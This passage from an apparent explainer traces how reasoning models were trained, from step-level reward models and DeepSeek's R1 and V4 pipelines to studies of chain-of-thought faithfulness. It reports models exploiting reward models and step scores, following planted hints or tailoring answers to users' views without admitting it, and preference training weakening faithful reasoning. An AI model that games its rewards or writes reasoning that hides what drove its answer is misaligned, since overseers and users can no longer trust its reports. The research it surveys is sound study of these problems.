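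Cost is the most obvious objection. Solutions in two common test sets average 7.1 and 13.4 steps (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Process Reward Models*), so labelling every step takes several times the work of labelling the result. People who can check advanced mathematics are also harder to find than people who can compare two emails.

It is often unclear what counts as a step, or as a correct one. A line of algebra is a natural unit, but an argument about history has no obvious equivalent. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that correctness becomes ambiguous after the first error, since a later step may follow logically from a false premise. Researchers also use the term "process reward model" both for models that estimate whether a step is correct and for models that estimate whether the solution is likely to end in the right answer.

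DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried step-level reward models while developing its reasoning model R1 but abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons: steps are hard to define, they are hard to label at scale, and the model tends to exploit the scores. The paper reports that these reward models were good at ranking finished answers but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. This is one company's experience, and DeepSeek published no figures for the failed attempt.

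### Models as step judges

By 2026, much of the labelling no longer came from people. One popular method, which *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) traces to a project called Math-Shepherd, has a model finish the solution many times from a given step:

step score = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations

If 6 of 8 continuations from a step reach the known answer, the step scores 0.75. This requires no human judgement of the steps, but like outcome supervision, it can reward bad reasoning that leads to the right answer. Tyrion's total is already 12 after the line about "2 days in a day", so nearly every continuation would end in 12 and that nonsensical line would score close to 1.

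*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that step labels based on continuations produced clearly worse reward models than labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. To address this, it kept only solutions where the continuation-based labels and the judge's labels marked the same step as wrong.

Newer judges often write out their reasoning before they score a step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge that labels every step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. The judge is rewarded only for that prediction, on the theory that checking the steps helps it predict correctly. The idea resembles what Uesato and colleagues noticed by accident in their outcome reward model.

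Developers have also extended step scores to agents, which act over many turns. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) applies them to data analysis and describes earlier uses in software engineering and web browsing, where one system checks progress against a list of subgoals. Web browsing divides into clearer steps, such as clicks and page loads, than an essay does.

Replacing human judges with models lowers the cost, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the model being trained can still exploit step scores, and *VeriGate* (2026) describes such scores as unsafe for use as the main reward. Some developers therefore make step scores depend on a check of the result. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method for writing code in which the model gets a bonus for good reasoning only if the finished program is correct.

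## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A computer can check some answers without a human rater or a reward model. It compares a final number with the known result, or runs a program against a set of tests, and returns 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Researchers call this score a verifiable reward. A wrong answer scores 0 however persuasive it is, unless the check fails to catch the error.

A verifiable reward deducts nothing for length, so long reasoning increases the reward wherever it raises accuracy. In the earlier invented example, by contrast, a scorer that couldn't spot errors rated direct answers higher than worked ones because the direct ones were shorter, even though the worked answers were right more often.

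### OpenAI's o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one isn't working.

The main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with short numerical answers for strong high-school students. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model, solved 9.3% according to the announcement's appendix, though the body gives 12%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics but only 8 in biology, which fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that written steps help most on problems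 that involve calculation.

Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation spent on each answer. OpenAI plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, which means each further gain required multiplying the computation.

OpenAI did not say in its announcement what the reward was, though checkable answers are a natural guess given the emphasis on mathematics and code. It did say that it wanted to be able to monitor the chain of thought, and argued that this requires leaving user preferences out of the chain of thought's training. It hid the raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary.

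Human trainers also compared early o1 with GPT-4o. They strongly preferred o1 for data analysis, coding and mathematics but not for some writing tasks, so people do not always prefer the model that reasons better.

### Rewards by rule in R1-Zero

DeepSeek gave a much fuller account in January 2025, and a later version appeared in *Nature* that September. *DeepSeek-R1* describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, without first training it on demonstrations. DeepSeek suspected that human-written solutions would limit the model, because they often leave out checking and reconsidering.

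R1-Zero's reward had two parts with equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a set form, such as a box, and a program compared it with the reference answer. For code, a program ran the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. The model earned the format part of the reward by putting its reasoning between a pair of tags, separate from the answer.

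DeepSeek did not use a reward model for these tasks because it had found that the model being trained learns to exploit one when reinforcement learning runs for a long time.

Every prompt also began by describing an assistant that thinks through the problem before answering, and the format reward enforced this order, so R1-Zero did not develop it independently. Neither the prompt nor the format reward specified how long the reasoning should be or what it should contain.

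### Comparing answers within a group

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO that it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO needs a value function to estimate the reward to expect. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and uses the group's average reward as the estimate. Each answer's advantage, which determines how training changes the probability of its tokens, is

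A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. The table shows the advantages for different numbers of right answers, counting only accuracy.

| Right answers out of 16 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
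| 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When few of the answers to a question are right, training strongly reinforces each right one. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question because the scores do not differ.

Suppose that 8 of the 16 answers are direct, with 2 right, and the other 8 show working, with 6 right. Half the answers are right, so a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. The average advantage is −0.5 for the direct answers and +0.5 for the worked ones. Training therefore makes working more likely, even though the accuracy reward depends only on the final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that the reward also doesn't ensure that the written steps affect the result.

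The accuracy reward also gives 0 to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so it encourages guessing, like the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised.

Dropping the value function saves memory, because developers no longer have to store another large network. But the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO usually needs far more answers per question than PPO does. DeepSeek also dropped the value function because it has to predict the final reward from a partial answer, which is difficult when the model may later abandon what it has written so far.

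GRPO was probably not essential to the result. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH problems, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but it came close after careful tuning.

### What R1-Zero learned

Each update used 32 questions with 16 answers each, so the 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million answers, about 20 times as many as InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also penalized the model less for moving away from its starting point. It used a KL coefficient of 0.001, compared with InstructGPT's 0.02, and every 400 updates it made the current model the new reference for the penalty.

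R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 answers. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The model's answers grew steadily longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. Longer answers would contain more of these words even if the style had not changed, so the count alone is weak evidence of more reflection. The style did change in places, though. Partway through solving one equation, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back to the first step.

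The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after 8,000. At update 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit may therefore explain part of what looks like a sudden discovery.

R1-Zero made a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It also did badly on open-ended requests, whose answers the rules could not score.

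### How DeepSeek turned R1-Zero into R1

The second model, R1, also started from the base model and went through four training stages. Two of them train the model by imitation, like InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning, and the last uses reward models again. The last column shows results on AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to everyday requests, with a correction for answer length.

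| Model | What the stage added | Counterpart in InstructGPT | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | Verifiable rewards only | None | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1 after stage 1 | Thousands of edited reasoning examples | Demonstrations | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 after stage 2 | Verifiable rewards | None | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 after stage 3 | About 800,000 examples, mostly written by models | Demonstrations | 78.1% | 62.1% |
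| R1 after stage 4 | Verifiable rewards and reward models | Reward model and preference training | 79.8% | 87.6% |

For the first stage, R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept readable ones with the right answer. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The resulting examples are demonstrations in InstructGPT's sense, but a model produced the reasoning and people mainly supplied the style.

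That style included the word "I", which R1-Zero had seldom used. DeepSeek chose it because users find first-person reasoning more engaging, but warned that it may lead them to trust the model too much. R1's reasoning therefore sounds human partly because of a product decision, and its human style is not evidence of how the model arrives at its answers.

The second stage repeated R1-Zero's reinforcement learning with an added language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. In a separate test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

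In the third stage, the model from stage two wrote new solutions and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. When a simple rule could not check an answer, the company's general model, DeepSeek-V3, compared it with a reference answer. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, some of them reused from DeepSeek-V3's training data. Some of these examples included a chain of thought, but a greeting such as "hello" got a reply without one, so the model also learned when to reason.

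The mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens and the general ones about 1,400, so R1 was trained to imitate far more written reasoning than InstructGPT's short demonstrations contained.

The fourth stage combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with reward models for everything else. To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had DeepSeek-V3 choose the better one in each. Using a model's judgements in place of human comparisons is called AI feedback. DeepSeek-V3 had to write its own answer before comparing the others and correct any mistakes it found, which InstructGPT's labellers did not have to do. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek also kept the overall lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar, to avoid the length bias that Singhal and colleagues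 had found.

The helpfulness reward covered only the final answer, so any preference for pleasing prose had little direct influence on the reasoning. A separate safety model scored the whole reply, including the reasoning.

DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates. When it trained for longer with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, much as Stiennon and colleagues had seen with summaries. That short stage still made R1 a better assistant, though it added little to its mathematics. It accounts for most of R1's improvement on AlpacaEval, where the score rose by about 25 points, compared with less than 2 on AIME.

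The AlpacaEval gain reflects another model's judgement, but people also rated R1 highly. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, R1 tied for first with o1 and a Google model in late January 2025, in a ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

R1 also solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, whose problems were new when DeepSeek tested it, so memorisation can't explain most of its success. Across 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% using about 8,800 tokens of reasoning on each, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% using 711. Taking a majority vote over 16 of GPT-4o's answers used more tokens in total than R1 did but barely improved the score. A model can correct its mistakes during one long attempt, whereas it repeats them across separate short ones. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the length of reasoning doesn't fully explain the gap.

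### New ability or better odds

OpenAI had argued in 2022 that InstructGPT's training mainly unlocked what GPT-3 could already do. Researchers soon asked the same about verifiable rewards.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training by giving them many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

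1 − (1 − p)^k

The table shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@128. The numbers are invented.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, chance per attempt | 2% | 60% |
| Problem B, chance per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average over both, one attempt | 2% | 30% |
| Average over both, 128 attempts | 92% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

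With so many attempts, a model might reach some right answers by guessing. For the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve, the researchers read every solution that reached the right answer. They found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Guessing therefore can't explain much on GSM8K, and it is hard for a program to pass many tests by luck.

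The researchers also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two sampled problems. They concluded that the training helps the model find good reasoning more efficiently but adds no fundamentally new kind. The ideal solution to InstructGPT's objective behaves in the same way.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed. DeepSeek found that a 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after training on R1's data, but 47.0% after reinforcement learning of its own. Unlike reinforcement learning, which has to start from what the model itself writes, distillation can bring in reasoning from another model.

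Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the gain matters to users, because a person who asks once gets the right answer far more often. Someone with 128 conflicting answers usually has no way to pick out the correct one.

### Habits already in the base model

If training can only build on what a model already writes, some base models should respond better than others. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

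Two base models with 3 billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama, started with low scores. After the same training with PPO, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. It also set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers then fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama now matched Qwen, and it did equally well when all the example solutions were wrong but showed the same habits. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% when the examples had empty reasoning or filler of the same length.

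This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two existing models, because the researchers changed the habits directly. It suggests that demonstrations prepare a model for reinforcement learning by showing it how to search for an answer, even when they don't show it the right one. Demonstrations can also do harm, since Qwen stopped exploring these habits after training on empty reasoning. But the experiment covered only small models and one game, and larger models may pick up the habits from ordinary text.

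DeepSeek's base model apparently wrote self-reflective remarks before any reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 problems with R1-Zero's prompt, and its responses included "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." After reinforcement learning, R1-Zero wrote such remarks more often, but its answers with them were not necessarily more accurate.

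These habits may even have come from other assistants. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether R1-Zero's method depended on copied reasoning, DeepSeek applied it to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1. The trained model reached 22.3% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruct version. So the method works without examples from o1, though the older model could still have learned from worked solutions from ChatGPT and textbooks.

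### Length from the formula

Liu and colleagues traced some of the growth in answer length during training, which may look like deeper thought, to the original GRPO formula. The formula averages each answer's contribution over its tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.005 in a 200-token answer but only −0.0005 in a 2,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones, which favors longer answers when the model is wrong.

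For right answers the effect reverses, and the formula reinforces short ones more strongly. It should therefore lengthen answers mainly on problems the model usually gets wrong. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer output than training on right answers alone.

The correction is to stop dividing by length. Liu and colleagues also stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing by it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Without it, a single right answer in the table of 16 answers would have an advantage of 0.94 instead of 3.87. Their version stopped wrong answers from growing ever longer without reducing accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also found the same performance trends with the corrected formula as with the standard one.

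It is unclear how much this affected R1-Zero. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, although the one in the earlier GRPO work does, and the paper doesn't discuss the difference. Length alone also can't explain R1-Zero's success, since filler did nothing for Llama. The added length is probably a mix of useful reasoning and some text that the training failed to discourage.

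### Replies to the sceptics

A model gets no reward to learn from on a problem it never solves, as in the first row of the table of 16 answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are exactly the problems that would require new reasoning. The paper attributes this limit to standard training and argues that a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems, can take a model past it.

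*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models build new lines of reasoning by getting better at the smaller tasks within them. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the whole problem 35% of the time. Its chance of at least one success in 128 attempts rises from 12% to almost 100%, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues observed.

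In this invented example, the base model could already solve the problem, but only once in 1,000 attempts. The dispute is hard to settle because researchers can describe the result as either a new ability or better odds of success. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain a solution given enough attempts. They regard up to about 1,000 attempts as realistic, but any such limit is a matter of judgment.

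The question was still open in October 2026, when *What RL Brings to Reasoning* compared several explanations on hard competition problems. Its subtitle, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", suggests a middle position, that training changes a few choices that matter a great deal. The paper examined only one trained model.

Yue and colleagues' result looks solid for the training they tested, which used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. They suggested that larger training runs, better exploration and tasks with many turns might change it. The result applies to the methods of early 2025 and doesn't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

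### DeepSeek-V4, a pipeline from 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the training of an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding, following instructions and acting as an agent. Each started from the base model, learned to imitate high-quality examples from its field and then went through GRPO. DeepSeek also trained specialists with different length limits and penalties, so users could choose between a quick answer and two levels of reasoning.

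When a rule or test could check an answer, DeepSeek used it to supply the reward. For other tasks, DeepSeek dropped the kind of reward model that InstructGPT had used. Instead, the model being trained judged answers itself against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should do. DeepSeek calls this a generative reward model. It also applied reinforcement learning to the judging, so the model learned to evaluate and answer at the same time. The method needed only a small, varied set of human annotations.

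A judge model that reasons through a rubric can catch errors that a reward model trained to output a single score would miss. But a model grading answers like its own may overlook mistakes that it also makes, and a rubric can leave out something people care about.

DeepSeek then merged more than ten specialists into one model through on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means that the student writes the text it learns from. At each token, training compares the student's probabilities with those of a specialist and moves the student closer:

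loss = Σ wᵢ KL(student ‖ specialist i)

The weight wᵢ reflects the importance of each specialist, and KL is the same measure of distance as in the KL penalty. Suppose the student gives "9" a probability of 60% and "27" a probability of 40%, while the mathematics specialist gives them 90% and 10%. The distance is

0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) = 0.31

and it falls to zero when the two agree.

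On-policy distillation differs from the imitation in R1's third stage, where the model learned from finished solutions. A student model that only copies good solutions gets no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation corrects the student at the points it reaches, and gives feedback on every token instead of one reward at the end. It completely replaced the combined reinforcement learning stage that DeepSeek had used for its previous model.

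### What is left of human feedback

In the pipelines DeepSeek has published, human feedback is no longer the main source of the training signal. The table compares them with InstructGPT's.

| Source of training signal | InstructGPT, 2022 | R1, 2025 | DeepSeek-V4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | About 13,000 written answers | People rewrote some model-written reasoning and checked more | Examples for each specialist, authorship not stated |
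| Human comparisons | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | Replaced by AI feedback for helpfulness | A small set of annotations of unspecified form |
| AI feedback | None | DeepSeek-V3 compared 66,000 pairs | The model judges answers by rubric |
| Verifiable rewards | None | Mathematics, code, science and logic | Tasks with easily checked results |
| On-policy distillation | None | None | Merges more than ten specialists |

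Both newer models still follow the general design of imitating examples and then learning from rewards. People's work has shifted to choosing problems, supplying reference answers, writing tests and rubrics, and editing the style of the reasoning. Their preferences also reach the models indirectly. DeepSeek-V3 had been through its own fine-tuning and preference training before it judged answers for R1, and it was told to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers, much as OpenAI's labellers had been.

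It is harder to tell how far this holds at other companies. OpenAI's announcement of o1 mentions human trainers only as judges of the finished model and gives no breakdown of the training data.

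## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model can write out a solution without using it to reach the answer. Researchers test for this by measuring influence, which is how much the answer depends on the steps, and faithfulness, which is whether the steps report what led to the answer. Suppose someone adds to the apple problem that a professor thinks the answer is 27, and the model switches its answer from 9 to 27. If the steps never mention the professor, they are unfaithful. They may still have influenced the answer by making 27 look right.

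### Cutting the steps short and adding errors

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the written steps influenced the answers of a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant trained with RLHF. The assistant wrote 100 chains of thought for each multiple-choice question. In one test, the researchers cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer immediately. In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there.

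In one problem, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those people own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The written steps had clearly affected the answer.

The middle columns of the table show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the chain or added a mistake.

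| Test | Differed after a cut | Differed after a mistake | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

On the school science questions, the written steps mostly explained an answer the assistant would have given without them. On LogiQA, the steps often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

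The second test probably slightly underestimates how much the written steps influence the answer. Up to a fifth of the inserted "mistakes" may not have been plausible ones, and an assistant that corrects a mistake will also keep its original answer.

Larger models relied less on their written steps. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. Models from 2026 show a similar difference. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) had models multiply large numbers with and without written steps. Most needed the steps, and GPT-5.5 gained 44 to 56 percentage points from them, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained at most 12. Written steps may therefore have little influence on a model's answer simply because the model is good at the task.

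### Planting a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the main test of faithfulness. They gave models prompts containing solved examples that were biased towards a particular answer. According to Lanham and colleagues, the models gave answers that fitted the bias, but in their chains of thought they gave other reasons and did not mention the bias.

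Later researchers ask each question with and without a hint, keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) did this with six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the Anthropic paper found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

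These rates are low, but ordinary instruct models do worse. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, told models that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When this changed the answer, R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", almost none of the models, including R1, gave this as the reason for changing their answer.

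Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the scoring was probably more lenient, and the R1 model available online may have changed.

The scoring method alone can change the results substantially. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the hint in 68.3% of the cases according to one automatic judge and in 98.9% according to another method. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how faithful a model is in general, but they do show that every model tested sometimes leaves out a hint that changed its answer.

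*Lie to Me* and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) both compare the reasoning with the final reply. In the second, an acknowledgement of the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of about 10,500 cases, only in the reply in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A user who reads only the reply would miss most of the acknowledgements.

### Instruct, reasoning and distilled models

In August 2025, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues measured influence and faithfulness in the same models in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*. They tested three instruct models, two reasoning models and three distilled models, which had learned by imitating R1's solutions. Most of the questions came from tests where Sprague and colleagues had found that written steps help little, such as CommonsenseQA. They added questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level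 science questions.

The distilled models changed their first answer after reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruct models and 24% for the reasoning models. The next table helps explain the difference by giving the accuracy of one 32-billion-parameter model of each type.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, direct | CommonsenseQA, with steps | LSAT analytical questions, direct | LSAT analytical questions, with steps |
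|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (instruct) | 87% | 86% | 34% | 36% |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 84% | 87% | 40% | 93% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (distilled) | 19% | 86% | 37% | 80% |

CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so guessing would score about 20%, and the distilled model's direct answers did no better. It changed so many of those answers because it couldn't answer the questions well without steps. On the LSAT's reading questions, it scored 86% both with and without steps.

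The reasoning models' results also vary widely around their average of 24%. QwQ's accuracy on the analytical questions rose by 53 points, so reasoning must have changed at least 53% of its answers there.

A model can also use its steps without changing its answer, for instance by considering an alternative and rejecting it. To detect this, the researchers tracked the model's confidence in its eventual answer after each step:

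cᵢ = P(final answer | question, steps 1 to i)

If a model's confidence in its answer is 95% before the first step and 96% after the last, the steps contributed very little to the answer. The instruct models' confidence was mostly flat, except on hard questions such as those in GPQA. The distilled models' confidence rose, often sharply at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this late jump as a sign that the model needed all the steps, but the last step may simply state the result. Among the reasoning models, Qwen3's confidence was usually flat, while QwQ's changed even when its answer stayed the same.

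To test faithfulness, the researchers gave the models two kinds of hints, a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and measured how often the models acknowledged them. On GPQA, QwQ acknowledged the professor's opinion in 41% of cases and the metadata in 33%. The distilled model of the same size acknowledged them in 43% and 17%, and the instruct model in 11% and 1%. So the distilled models, which relied on their steps most, were not the most faithful.

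Influence and faithfulness also did not always occur together within a single answer. In some chains from the smaller distilled models, confidence in the hinted answer rose as the model wrote, so the reasoning had helped to produce the answer, but the chain never acknowledged the hint. QwQ showed the reverse on GPQA. Its chain acknowledged the hint, but its confidence in the hinted answer was high from the start and barely changed.

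*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found a similar split by inserting thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' reasoning. The inserted thoughts reliably changed the answers, but the models rarely mentioned these thoughts when asked to explain.

### Newer models

In October 2026 Dhoot and colleagues tested 11 recent models on science questions that each model could normally answer correctly, but planted a wrong answer as a hint in the text around each question. GPT-5.5 followed the hint without acknowledging it 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same option with no hint. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the difference was 3 points. Each model answered just 60 questions, so small differences between models mean little.

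When the models had to calculate the hinted answer, GPT-5.5's figure fell to 5 points, and most of the other models also rarely followed the hint silently. This fits the idea that a model must write down a calculation too long for a single pass through its layers. But the models may also have been less likely to use such a hint at all, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Real prompts contain subtler hints than a planted answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 15 open-weight models received information about a user's views, such as the user's political leanings before a question about resettling refugees. When an answer matched those views, the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor the answer to them. All 15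 models mentioned this less often when the views were only implied, for example by the user's emails, than when a summary stated them. They also mentioned it less often when the information came from a tool instead of the user's message.

More encouraging evidence comes from a test of whether explanations are useful for prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other models predict how a model would answer a slightly different question, with and without its explanation of the first answer. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

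gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that explanations remove, so raising accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gains were between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations were more useful than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

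About 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. Explanations can be informative on average and still be badly wrong in particular cases.

### What preference training contributes

A rater sees the text of an answer but not how the model produced it. If one model solves a problem and another copies the result from a hint and writes the same solution, both get the same reward. Raters may therefore reward a persuasive explanation even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Preference training could make the written steps less faithful in this way, but only a few experiments have tested whether it does.

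The most direct evidence comes from *Truthful or Fabricated?* by Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025). They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an instruct model, algebra problems and a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the book's solutions. A reward model then picked the best of 16 responses. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that mentioned using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

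Much of that rise came from selecting better answers rather than from more copying. The advantage of having the solution in the prompt shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0.

In the other test, which gives stronger evidence, the model had to choose a male or female pronoun in a sentence about someone with a stated profession, without relying on stereotypes. When the reward model chose the response, the effect of the profession on stereotyped answers grew from 7.6 points to 20.9, while the share of responses that acknowledged it rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. Training with DPO on the reward model's choices had similar results. In seven of eight comparisons, the model relied more on the forbidden information, and its acknowledgements did not rise to match.

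Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the reward model an additional input that showed whether the answer changed when they removed the forbidden information. The reward could then depend partly on how the assistant reached its answer, as well as on the text.

In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models at successive stages of training. They replaced a model's steps with correct or corrupted ones and measured how much its accuracy changed. The average change was 20.4 points for the base model Mistral 7B, 17.9 after supervised fine-tuning and 13.8 after DPO. Both supervised fine-tuning and DPO therefore weakened the link between steps and answers on average, though on one of the six tasks the link was strongest after DPO.

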